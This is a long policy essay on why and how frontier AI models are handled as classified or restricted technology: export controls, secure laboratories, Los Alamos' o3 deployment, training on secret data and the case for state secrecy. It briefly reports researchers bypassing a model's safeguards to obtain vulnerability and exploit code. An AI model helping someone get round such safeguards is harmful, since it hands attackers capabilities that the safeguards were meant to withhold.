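# Why powerful AI is handled as classified technology in secure laboratories

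## What "classified" means and which parts of an AI system can be secret

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as Claude Mythos 5, which the American company Anthropic released in June 2026. Since 2024, governments and AI companies have begun to keep some frontier models on isolated networks in guarded buildings and to give access only to people they have vetted. People often call AI kept this way "classified AI". States have long handled weapons data in much the same way.

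Classified information is information that a government has formally marked secret, with criminal penalties for unauthorised disclosure. No government appears to have classified AI as a whole. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the public document that now governs AI in US defence and intelligence agencies, President Trump told those agencies to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff without delay. He also ordered a classified annex. The secret parts are some of the data, tests, deployments and government frameworks around the models. The model files themselves mostly belong to companies, which guard them.

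### Four things that people call "classified AI"

*Classified use* means running an ordinary model on secret material. If an intelligence analyst asks a model to summarize secret reports, the summary is as secret as the reports, but the model may be much the same product that a law firm rents. *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic described itself in June 2024 as the first company to deploy frontier models on classified US government networks. By May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on its classified systems. Anthropic was not among them, after a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance.

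In *classified training*, an agency goes further and trains a model, or adjusts a finished one, on secret documents. Training changes the model's internal numbers until its output resembles the training text, and models sometimes reproduce passages word for word. Nobody can reliably remove a secret paragraph from those billions of numbers, so it is prudent to guard the whole model file as closely as the most secret document that went into it. The White House memorandum leaves room for classified training by allowing agencies to customise a commercial product or develop their own when commercial products don't meet their security or mission needs.

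In *classified testing*, the test is secret but the model need not be. The main example is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). In it, Trump told several departments to build a classified benchmark to measure what AI models can do in cyber operations. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models qualify. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order explicitly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing.

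Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, explains that the benchmark is kept secret because adversaries could otherwise work out which exploits the government can and cannot detect. She also notes that a model's own developers may never learn how it scored if they lack a security clearance. Tucker (2026), in *As AI models break free, White House works with firms*, reported in August that officials were also preparing secret safety measures with companies. In mid-October, according to Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, the administration had still not released its framework, so outsiders could not tell which models it covers. An unpublished framework is not necessarily classified, but outsiders cannot easily tell the difference. Conner calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system, even though the June order ruled out licensing.

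Under *restricted release*, the state limits who may use a company's model without marking the model secret. Of the cases in this section, it most resembles classification, though it is the least related to it. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and the more heavily safeguarded Fable 5, the US government ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, in the United States or abroad. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everybody.

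The legal tool was export control. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. When Commerce withdrew the restriction on 30 June, it told Anthropic that the models no longer needed a licence for export or for "deemed export", according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). A deemed export is the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments before the restriction was lifted. OpenAI also received a request to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to the German broadcaster DW.

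Export control and classification exclude different people. Under the June order, an American with no clearance and no special reason for access could lawfully have used Fable 5 if Anthropic had been able to keep it running for Americans, but a foreign engineer who had helped build it could not. Classification would have barred both. The June episode is therefore weak evidence that the United States "already classifies" AI models, and the spread of commercial models onto secret networks is no evidence of it.

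### Why a general skill is hard to fence off

A dual-use technology has both civilian uses and military or harmful ones. Many things are dual-use in a weak sense, such as a lorry that can carry bread or shells. AI is a harder case because a frontier model is valuable for its general reasoning, and harmful uses rely on the same reasoning as useful ones.

A warhead drawing describes one object, and hardly anybody needs it to do a job, so a government can list such drawings and lock them in a safe with little effect on civilian life. Restricting the ability to find flaws in software would affect far more civilian work. A programmer at a bank and an intruder both search the same code for the mistake that would let someone in, and their work is identical until the programmer repairs the mistake or the intruder exploits it. A model that is good at finding such mistakes can therefore help either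 of them.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview identified thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, according to the Tom's Hardware article *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. Anthropic shares its Mythos models with selected partners for defensive work, but attackers could use the same findings to break into systems.

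The June dispute arose from this ambiguity. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the government's alarm to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify a number of software flaws. In one case it also produced code that demonstrated how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work and that weaker models, several of them from other companies, could do the same. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but it named the models it tested, so others can check. Anthropic then trained a stricter filter, which by its own account blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it could not do this without also flagging more harmless requests from people writing and debugging ordinary code.

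Governments also want to keep some AI work secret while making AI tools widely available. The White House order that set up the classified benchmark also told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI-enabled security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. A government would be unlikely to distribute warhead drawings this way. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the order as treating AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging attack vector.

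### Levels, clearances, rooms and networks

The vocabulary of state secrecy is much older than AI, and most of it is simpler than it sounds.

The United States classifies information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much harm its disclosure would probably do to national security. The standard is "damage" for Confidential, "serious damage" for Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. A routine report on a unit's equipment might be Confidential, while the name of a spy in a foreign ministry might be Top Secret.

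A clearance is a government's formal finding that a person may receive classified information. Investigators examine matters such as debts, criminal records and foreign ties. An electrician rewiring an intelligence building may need a clearance, just as an analyst does. A company's own background check, however strict, is not a clearance, though the White House memorandum makes the distinction slightly less sharp by inviting agencies to help willing AI companies vet personnel.

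Need to know is the rule that a cleared person may see only what the job requires. Hospitals apply a similar rule when they let a nurse open the records of patients on her ward but not those of her neighbour. The rule is hard to apply to general-purpose AI. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which President Biden signed and Trump rescinded in June 2026, forecast that systems built on a shared, multi-purpose AI capability would replace many single-purpose government tools. If one model does the work of fifty tools, the users of all fifty need access to it. An agency would struggle to restrict the model itself, though it could still restrict which documents each user may give it.

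A SCIF (sensitive compartmented information facility) is a room or building constructed and accredited for the most closely held intelligence. People who work in one typically leave their phones in a locker outside, and the walls keep conversations from being heard in the corridor.

A system is air-gapped when it has no network connection to the outside world. An office computer with its cable pulled out and its wireless card removed is air-gapped, and files get in or out only if somebody carries them. This is close to impossible for a company that sells access to its model. In a study of how to protect frontier models from theft, the American policy research organisation RAND (2024) points out that commercial models must be available online almost constantly, which limits how far a company can isolate them. A government can air-gap the copy it runs for itself, but the copy that serves paying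 customers has to stay connected.

### What a laboratory has to protect

A frontier laboratory holds at least six kinds of thing worth stealing.

- Weights are the numbers that a model learned in training. Whoever has the file and suitable computers can run the model. An intruder can copy the file over a network, an insider can walk out with it on a drive, or the company can publish it, after which the developer has lost control for good, as Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, stresses. The thief gets the finished product with no restrictions and nobody watching. RAND lists only two further requirements: computing power, and the model's architecture (its structure before training begins), which a thief might infer from the weights. In 2024 RAND already knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its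 time had leaked irreversibly.
- Training code is the software that runs the training process across thousands of chips. Many engineers work on it every day and it takes up little space, so one copied folder or stolen laptop may be enough. The thief saves a good deal of engineering time but still has to find the chips, the data and the money for a run.
- Algorithmic insights are the methods and know-how for building a model, including knowledge of what failed. They leak through conversation, published papers and job changes. RAND makes the point about architecture, which can leave "in the mind of an engineer" and which researchers and engineers need to know in order to do their work. A rival with the insights can build its own models, and go on to build better ones. Stolen weights only get older.
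- Training data often comes from public sources or commercial aggregators, as RAND notes, so the laboratory never had exclusive control of it. A rival can frequently collect or buy something similar. The exceptions are customers' conversations, answers that the company paid specialists to write and, in classified training, the secret documents themselves. There the thief gains the content directly.
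- Outputs leave the building by design, since customers pay for them. A rival can gather them in bulk and train a new model on them to copy some of the original's abilities, a technique known as distillation, without ever touching the weights. The White House memorandum singles out malicious distillation as something that agencies should help companies to resist. In classified use an output may also be a secret in its own right.
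- Chips are physical goods, and they leak through theft, smuggling or resale. They teach the thief nothing about how to build a model. They do decide whether a thief can run stolen weights for a handful of users or for an army.

Officials have not always drawn this boundary in the same place. The current White House memorandum's definition of the "AI technology stack" includes hardware, data pipelines, models, security measures and applications, but has no separate layer for know-how. The 2024 memorandum was more explicit about know-how. In it, Biden told the committee that reviews foreign investments to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to training techniques and algorithmic improvements. He also told it to look for "critical technical artifacts", meaning items that would substantially lower the cost of recreating or using powerful AI.

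Classification protects information, so it could in principle apply to an AI system's weights, code, insights or data. It does little to protect chips that the manufacturer sells by the thousand, and even less to protect answers that customers have already read.

### How large the file is, and what it cost

A model's parameters are the individual numbers in its weights. Take a model with one trillion of them, and store each in one byte:

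1,000,000,000,000 parameters × 1 byte = 1,000,000,000,000 bytes = 1 terabyte

At two bytes per parameter, a more precise format, the file doubles to two terabytes. Shops sell drives of either capacity that are about the size of a matchbox. Companies seldom publish the parameter counts of their best models, so a trillion is only a round number. It is roughly consistent with RAND's 2024 statement that the weights of frontier models were reaching terabytes.

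RAND, citing Stanford University's AI Index, puts the cost of training at $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both models date from 2023, and a frontier training run today very probably costs more. If the $78 million run produced a one-terabyte file, each megabyte, roughly the size of one compressed photograph, would represent $78 of training. A thief who steals the file avoids the training cost and pays only the much smaller cost of running the model. RAND put that computing cost at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), or about 750 words of English.

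RAND is nevertheless fairly hopeful because the weights are so large. A terabyte fits on a pocket-sized drive, but it is a lot to send over a network and far larger than an architecture that an engineer can memorise, so a company has a better chance of noticing or preventing an unauthorised copy. Most people who use the weights also do not need to read the whole file, so a company can let them work through an interface that resists copying. Companies may not be using these advantages, though. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (2026), a second-hand account of a Financial Times report, puts OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third of RAND's five security levels, which is not enough to stop a capable state.

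### Three positions

People who accept all of this still disagree about what to keep secret. One camp would treat the most capable models, and the insights behind them, as state secrets. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) partly supports this view by calling laboratory security a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision, though a state can take on that responsibility without classifying anything. A second camp would protect the weights but leave the science open. A third opposes secrecy, partly because, as Hickok argues, the public cannot check what it cannot see. The camps disagree about whether the law lets a government classify what a private company has built, how long secrecy would keep rivals behind, whether buildings and hardware can withstand attack by a determined state, and whether the cleaners,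 repair crews and maintenance systems that every building needs would expose the secret anyway.

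## How government laboratories hold and use frontier models

Some of the arrangements these camps argue about already exist. Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, where American scientists built the first atomic bomb, put one of OpenAI's frontier models on a classified network in 2025. The laboratory and the company have published accounts of the project, and a journalist has visited the machine.

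### Venado

On 30 January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest "o-series" models on Venado, its newest supercomputer. These are reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. The laboratory planned to move Venado to a classified network and share it with Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the other two US nuclear weapons laboratories. *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (OpenAI, 2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft on the deployment, review nuclear uses selectively, and have OpenAI researchers with security clearances advise on safety.

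Until then Venado had done open science on subjects such as new materials, disease and the electricity grid. In Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025), Mark Chadwick, who runs simulation and computation at the laboratory, explained that the plan had always been to move the machine to the secure network, and that the move came quickly because AI was developing so fast. Joshua Keating, who visited the laboratory in January 2026 for Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, reports that the move cut off several research projects.

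In May 2025, according to Vox, OpenAI sent the weights of o3, then one of its best reasoning models, to Los Alamos in locked metal briefcases with armed security. The account is second-hand, since the reporter does not claim to have seen the delivery and neither OpenAI nor the laboratory mentions briefcases in its announcements. It is plausible, though, because carrying weights on a drive avoids sending them over a network, where someone could copy them.

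On 28 August, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that o3 was running on Venado and that the machine had moved to the classified network "earlier this year". Vox puts the move in August. If Vox's dates for the weights' arrival and Venado's move are both right, the weights were at Los Alamos for up to three months before the move. Vox also reports that the laboratory's computers have no connection to the wider internet, so this was probably not reckless. But some of the people who had access to Venado in those months may not have had clearances for weapons work.

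The laboratory listed two main uses: studying how plutonium ages, which matters for old warheads, and ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats. Teresa Robbins, then acting head of the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US nuclear weapons programme, said the agency was already using its computing power and AI to analyse diagnostic data and to improve the design of experiments and the running of its facilities.

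Venado now runs both weapons simulations and o3. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so scientists test designs and ageing parts on a computer, using records from more than 1,000 past explosions. Scientists at the three laboratories also use o3 as a chatbot from their desktop computers. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that he was surprised by how fast people became dependent on it. His remark is evidence that o3 is popular, but neither the laboratory nor OpenAI has given figures in these accounts for how much faster or better the weapons work has become.

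It is harder to find out which models run on Venado now. *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science* (2026), a Los Alamos National Laboratory factsheet from August, still lists Venado among the laboratory's strengths but names no model. A year earlier, NNSA (2025) had already been less specific than the laboratory, writing "o-series" in its version of the launch announcement where Los Alamos wrote "o3". OpenAI had reached GPT-5.6 by June 2026. Either Los Alamos has loaded a newer model without naming it, or its scientists are using one well behind what OpenAI sells.

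The second possibility is more likely on a closed network than elsewhere. A company can replace the model behind its website overnight, but each new version on an isolated machine requires another physical delivery and another round of checks. New hardware also takes time to arrive. Vox expected the laboratory's next two supercomputers, Mission and Vision, to debut in the summer of 2026, one for weapons research and one for less secret science. NNSA (2026) said in July that a first server was arriving that summer for testing, with full deployment in 2027 and 2028.

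Brandon Williams, who heads the NNSA, told an Amazon conference that the government "can no longer set the pace" and cannot keep up with industry if it takes five to seven years to buy a system, according to FedScoop's *NNSA aims to balance modernization, asset protection amid Genesis Mission*. His solution is the cloud, meaning computers that a supplier runs and updates for many users. On 30 June 2026, the NNSA announced a cloud built with Amazon for secret "Restricted Data", which is nuclear weapons information that US law treats as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it (NNSA, 2026). MeriTalk's *NNSA Launches First Enterprise Cloud Authorized for Secret/Restricted Data* reports that the cloud is meant to link laboratories, plants and production sites, and to host the agency's first work for the Genesis Mission, President Trump's programme for AI in the national laboratories.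 The NNSA's weapons office had already paid for a $10 million pilot of AI in a classified cloud, according to FedScoop's *NNSA taps AWS for $10M Genesis Mission pilot*.

*CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) describes a plan to run a commercial AI cloud for intelligence agencies inside data centres accredited as SCIFs. Such a cloud should make it easier to keep models current, but it also puts more people and sites on the same system, so a single intruder or careless administrator could do more damage than on a single machine at one site.

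### What changes when the file is loaded

The o3 model carried in briefcases to Los Alamos was a commercial product. Answering questions does not change a model's weights, because the computer only reads them, so after a year of weapons work the weights on the laboratory's Venado supercomputer should be identical to the ones OpenAI kept in California. The secrecy comes from everything around the weights, including the weapons work.

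Suppose a scientist asks a model why a certain weapon component cracks after forty years at a certain temperature. A foreign weapons designer would learn from the question alone which part is failing. He could learn more from the answer, even if the model worked it out from public chemistry, because the answer would connect that chemistry to a real weapon. The system also keeps traces of both in its memory and logs. The laboratory therefore has to guard queries and outputs as closely as the documents that scientists paste into the system.

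The laboratory cannot simply return its copy of the model to OpenAI, because a drive that has been inside a secret machine may have picked up secret data, and it is very hard to prove that it hasn't. Security officers ordinarily treat such a drive as secret and wipe or destroy it under supervision. OpenAI has the original and does not need the copy back, but it does have an interest in knowing that the copy is gone once the laboratory stops using it. Neither party explains in its announcements how that would work.

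Servicing the model is awkward for the same reason. If o3 starts giving strange answers about plutonium, an engineer investigating the problem will probably have to read the questions, which requires a clearance that the people who know the model best may not have. OpenAI also cannot monitor Venado from its offices as it can monitor its ordinary customers' use. Anthropic, by contrast, could study the bypass of Fable 5 and tighten its filter. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that OpenAI has written bans on mass domestic surveillance and on directing autonomous weapons into its Pentagon contracts. On a network it can't see, however, the company depends on cleared staff or the customer's word to know whether anybody breaks them.

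Removing a model can take months, as the Pentagon found after its dispute with Anthropic. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would provide ChatGPT for classified settings, effectively replacing Anthropic, according to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026). *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that six months later the Pentagon was still moving its classified work to other suppliers and expected to finish by October. Deleting a file takes minutes, so most of the time presumably goes to replacing the software and habits that people have built around the model.

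### Training on secret data

OpenAI and Los Alamos describe o3 on Venado as processing classified material without being trained on it. MIT Technology Review (2026) reported in March that the Pentagon planned to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Its source, a US defence official speaking on background, expected the training to make the models more accurate at certain tasks.

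The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* describes a plan in which a company would bring a copy of its model to an accredited data centre, where the Pentagon would supply the classified data for training. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and only with a clearance. Officials would first train models on unclassified material, such as commercial satellite images, to find out how well the method works.

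Ownership of the data is easier to determine than ownership of the trained model, which would combine a company's most valuable property with the government's secrets. The company couldn't take the model back to its own laboratory, and the government couldn't treat it as an ordinary military document without settling what it owes the company. The public descriptions of the plan do not resolve this.

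A model that may repeat its training data needs the same protection as that data, so clearance to enter the building is not enough to use it. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model might reveal an agent's name to military users who are not cleared to know it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek summary of the MIT Technology Review report. That leak would break the need-to-know rule even though everyone in the example works for the same armed forces.

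A filing system can check a reader's permissions before it opens a document. A trained model offers no such check, because training spreads each document's influence across a great many weights and leaves nothing to lock. One remedy is to train a separate model for each body of secrets. With ten bodies of secrets, that means ten models, which sounds manageable. But an analyst cleared for three of them will want a model that has learned from all three, and the number of possible combinations is

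2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023.

In practice, an agency would either train a few models on narrow collections of data, which loses much of the benefit of a general-purpose model, or train one on a larger collection and clear every user for everything in it, which abandons the need-to-know rule.

Retrieval-augmented generation is a less risky method. The model keeps its ordinary commercial weights, and a separate program fetches relevant documents for each question after checking what the user may see. The documents are not added to the weights. The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* describes companies that sell such systems to defence agencies. It also cites Emily Harding, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a policy institute in Washington, who says that too much data creates security risks and too little makes the tool less useful. Retrieval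 is probably the better default where analysts mainly need to find and summarise reports. The case for training is stronger when the model can only learn a skill from secret examples, such as learning to recognise a weapon from thousands of classified images.

It is not clear whether the Pentagon has gone ahead with training models on secret intelligence. The deals it announced on 1 May concerned the use of AI on classified networks, and Newsmax's account of them does not mention training. In September, Vincent reported "early enterprise deployments of military-tuned frontier AI models". That could mean models trained on secret intelligence, or models adjusted with unclassified manuals and military jargon. The second would fit the Pentagon's plan to begin with unclassified data. The contracts might show which is right, but they are hard to get. The news site The Intercept had to sue for records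 of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

It is also unclear whether AI models have been trained on nuclear test data. Vox describes the records of past tests as already being used for this. Four months later, Los Alamos said that sustained investment would make it possible to build "frontier-class AI models" with its weapons-test data. The laboratory is better placed to know than Vox, so such a model is more likely an ambition than a finished system, though smaller models trained on the test data may well exist.

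### Testing before release

The US government also gets some models before the public does. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had signed earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, the new agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had by then run more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

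In a classified setting, testers can ask questions that they could not put to a public chatbot. To learn whether a model can help someone build a nuclear weapon, an expert has to compare its answers with real design information, which is secret, as are any answers that match it. The companies also supply versions with weaker safeguards, because testers learn little from a refusal about what the model could do for someone who got round it. These versions would be more dangerous than the commercial product if stolen, so they need to be guarded too.

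Besides CAISI, the NSA also tests models, and it has taken a key role in the voluntary testing programme that followed Executive Order 14409. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part. According to Broadband Breakfast, OpenAI has suggested that federal testing could go through CAISI instead. The division of work between CAISI, a civilian standards body, and the NSA, a spy agency, does not look settled.

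### The unclassified side of a nuclear laboratory

Briefcases and isolated networks protect a laboratory's most sensitive systems, but Jacob Wentz, a research intern at CSIS, argues in the center's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* that an attacker would do better to start with less protected ones. Classified nuclear weapons systems sit on air-gapped networks, but staff do much of the related work, such as preparing data, running scientific models and collaborating with companies, on less restricted systems. A spy who breaks into one of these to steal an AI company's methods might also obtain information about nuclear work.

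Wentz expects that as laboratories harden their own systems, attackers will turn to the companies and universities that share data with the laboratories. He points to Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, which has used stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts to collect data from valuable targets. The Trump administration's proposed American Science Cloud, which would make laboratory data easier for outsiders to use, would give such a group more places to attack. Wentz proposes checking every member's identity and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories.

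Wentz also warns that if American officials find an intruder near nuclear systems, they may not be able to tell whether the intruder came for commercial secrets or was preparing an attack on the arsenal. They might then retaliate far more strongly than they would over ordinary theft. This danger has little to do with the value of what the intruder takes. Wentz thinks it could deter some spies, though it would also make a mistake more dangerous.

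His argument is sensible but rests mostly on inference. He shows that state hackers use weak partners elsewhere, but he cites no case in which they reached nuclear information this way. He also concedes that closed networks are "not immune", which newer evidence supports. In June 2026 an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly sensitive government systems within hours, during tests with intelligence agencies. Finley (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*, notes the official's caution that finding a flaw within hours is not the same as exploiting it in that time. Senator Mark Warner had earlier put it much more strongly, telling a hearing that the tool "broke into almost all of our classified systems" and attributing the claim to the head of the NSA.

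Even by the official's milder account, closed networks have many flaws, and their advantage is that outsiders struggle to reach them. Wentz's ranking therefore probably holds for hackers working from abroad, but it is a much weaker guide to the risk from insiders. Los Alamos seems to allow for this risk. Vox describes a library of magnetic tapes there that holds nuclear data too sensitive to keep on any accessible network.

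### Allies and China

The best-known suppliers are American, which is a problem for America's allies but not for Los Alamos. *NATO's thumbs-up for AWS shows Europe still needs America* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amazon's cloud business became the first provider approved to handle sensitive data for every NATO member, including Britain and Germany. The approval concerns where data may be held, and it doesn't establish whether a British weapons laboratory runs a frontier model, or which one.

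When Washington ordered Anthropic in June to cut off foreign nationals, it made no exception for allies. A defence ministry that rents an American model through an American cloud could lose access the same way. A ministry with its own copy on a closed machine, like the one at Los Alamos, could keep using it, at least technically. Allies therefore have a good reason to want the model's weights, and Washington has a reason to hesitate before releasing them. OpenAI has cyber defence partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Germany and the European Union's cybersecurity agency, according to Broadband Breakfast, but such partnerships need not involve handing over any weights.

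Newsmax notes that Chinese developers have made key components of some of their systems public. When these include the weights, a state laboratory in any country can load the model onto a closed network without the developer's help or knowledge. Public weights don't need to be guarded in transit, but the questions scientists ask the model are still secret. Open releases don't show how Beijing guards unreleased models or the people who build them. The Pentagon also sees the appeal of open models. Its May deals included Nvidia and the start-up Reflection, which both make them, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, has called an "American alternative" to Chinese open models a priority.

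## The case for treating the most capable models as state secrets

Los Alamos guards its copy of o3 mainly because of the questions weapons scientists ask it. Advocates of state secrecy want the government to also guard the original model and the know-how behind it, because they think a sufficiently capable model is itself a weapon.

The best-known advocate is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI safety researcher who published a book-length essay, *Situational Awareness*, in June 2024. He thought companies might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that equals people at all kinds of mental work, by about 2027. In the chapter *Lock Down the Labs*, he wrote that the secrets of AGI would soon deserve the same protection as the blueprints of the B-21 bomber. He said the laboratories were guarding them like "random SaaS software", ordinary business software rented over the internet.

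1. The most capable models will give their owner a military advantage. Aschenbrenner calls them "the most powerful weapon mankind has ever created". His main reason is that a model able to do AI research could help build a better one, so a lead of a few months might become decisive.
2. The advantage lies in a file and in know-how, and people can copy both. A thief who takes them matches years of work and enormous spending.
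3. Rivals will try to take them. Once China's leaders understand what AGI is worth, Aschenbrenner expects them to spend billions of dollars and use thousands of people on the attempt.
4. A company cannot stop a state that makes the theft its first priority. Aschenbrenner cites an unnamed security expert who estimated that China could probably still get the weights after an all-out private effort to protect them.
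5. The state must therefore impose secrecy. Only a government can vet staff intensively, threaten leakers with prison and draw on the experience of an agency like the NSA.

Aschenbrenner worried first about the methods for building later systems, which he said were already leaking at parties in San Francisco. He conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights would not help China much. His estimate of the methods' value starts from a trend in which better methods cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of about three each year.

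10^0.5 ≈ 3.2 times less computing after one year

10^(0.5 × 2) = 10 times less after two years

10^(0.5 × 4) = 100 times less after four years

If American laboratories are two to four years ahead in method, keeping their methods secret is worth as much to them as having 10 to 100 times the computing power. He estimates that US controls on chip exports raise computing costs for Chinese laboratories perhaps threefold. A rival who obtained one year's worth of American methods would therefore cancel the effect of the controls. The arithmetic is sound, but it depends on the lead being that long.

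Aschenbrenner supports the third step partly with a case of ordinary theft. According to an American indictment he quotes, a Google engineer named Ding pasted source code into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to his own account. Google probably had the best security in the industry, but it didn't catch the theft for a while. One dishonest employee is weak evidence of what an intelligence service would attempt, but if he could get the code out with a note-taking app, a trained spy presumably could too.

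### What state secrecy would involve

Aschenbrenner would put the models in air-gapped data centres, guarded like the most secure military bases. Researchers would hold clearances, work in secure rooms (SCIFs), submit to constant monitoring and have less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve any code before it ran, and the NSA or a similar body would keep attacking the system to find its weak points. He wants the same protection for the computers that run the models for users, because they also hold the weights. Taken literally, this requirement would end the public sale of the most capable models.

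He accepts that all this would slow research. His answer is that a 10% slowdown may ruin one company in competition with others, but the country gains if every company accepts it, because it keeps an edge that it would otherwise lose completely. A crude way to put this is

edge = speed of research × share of results kept secret

On his assumptions, strict security gives an edge of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the present arrangement gives 1 × 0 = 0. Those assumptions are extreme. If security instead halved the speed of research and cut leakage only from 60% to 30%, the edge would be 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 with security and 1 × 0.4 = 0.4 without it, so the country would do slightly better to keep the present arrangement. Nobody seems to have measured either the slowdown or the leakage. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, an essay that agrees with him about how weak company security is, predicts that state-proof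 security would slow research "a lot", including research on making AI safe.

His better reply is that a lead of one or two years gives a country time to stop and check whether a dangerous system is safe, while a lead of one or two months probably doesn't. He also points out that theft would help others besides the Chinese government. North Korea or a terrorist group could run a stolen model without its safeguards, which would be dangerous even if the United States stayed well ahead.

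### The Manhattan Project comparison

Advocates often invoke the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, but they want different things from it. In *The Project*, a later chapter of his essay, Aschenbrenner predicts some form of government AGI project by 2027 or 2028 because "No startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. A prediction-market question, *"Manhattan Project" for AGI before 2029?*, quotes his forecast that a few hundred core researchers would move to a secure location. He seems to have reached this view reluctantly. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a critical retrospective on the essay, quotes alongside the plan his statement that he would "almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry".

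The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, gave the comparison official standing. In November 2024 it recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it, the first of its 32 recommendations according to MeriTalk. But the quoted recommendation is about money and speed, and Congress could fund such a programme while leaving much of the science public. It therefore supports the fifth step less than its wording suggests.

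*How big could an AI Manhattan Project get?*, from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a unified national project could reach a training run of about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations by the end of 2027, instead of by the end of the decade. The project would cost a smaller share of the economy each year than NASA did during the Apollo programme. Pooling the computers that companies already have would alone bring progress forward by about a year. Those gains come from size, which doesn't require secrecy. The United States ran Apollo, also a huge project, largely in public.

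Aschenbrenner bases his argument for secrecy on an episode from 1940. Enrico Fermi, working in the United States, had found that graphite could probably slow neutrons enough to sustain a chain reaction. His fellow physicist Leo Szilard begged him not to publish. Fermi lost his temper but eventually agreed. Early in 1941 the German physicist Walther Bothe measured graphite wrongly and concluded that it would not work. The Germans had no published figure to check his result against, so their project chose heavy water instead. Aschenbrenner thinks this mistake doomed the project.

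The story doesn't establish much about state secrecy. Szilard got his way by persuading a colleague, which supports voluntary silence among scientists at least as well as it supports a secrecy law. Fermi's silence also mattered only because Bothe made an error. Even after the government imposed secrecy with fences, guards and clearances, Soviet spies got the bomb's design out of Los Alamos.

Some people in the industry now make a looser comparison with nuclear technology. Simon Mattias Koser, co-founder of the AI start-up Tzafon, defended government review of new models by telling R&D World (2026) that nuclear power also has good uses, and that "maybe you don't want everyone to have access to knowledge" about making weapons of mass destruction. Such review requires far less secrecy than Aschenbrenner's plan.

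### Which step each critic denies

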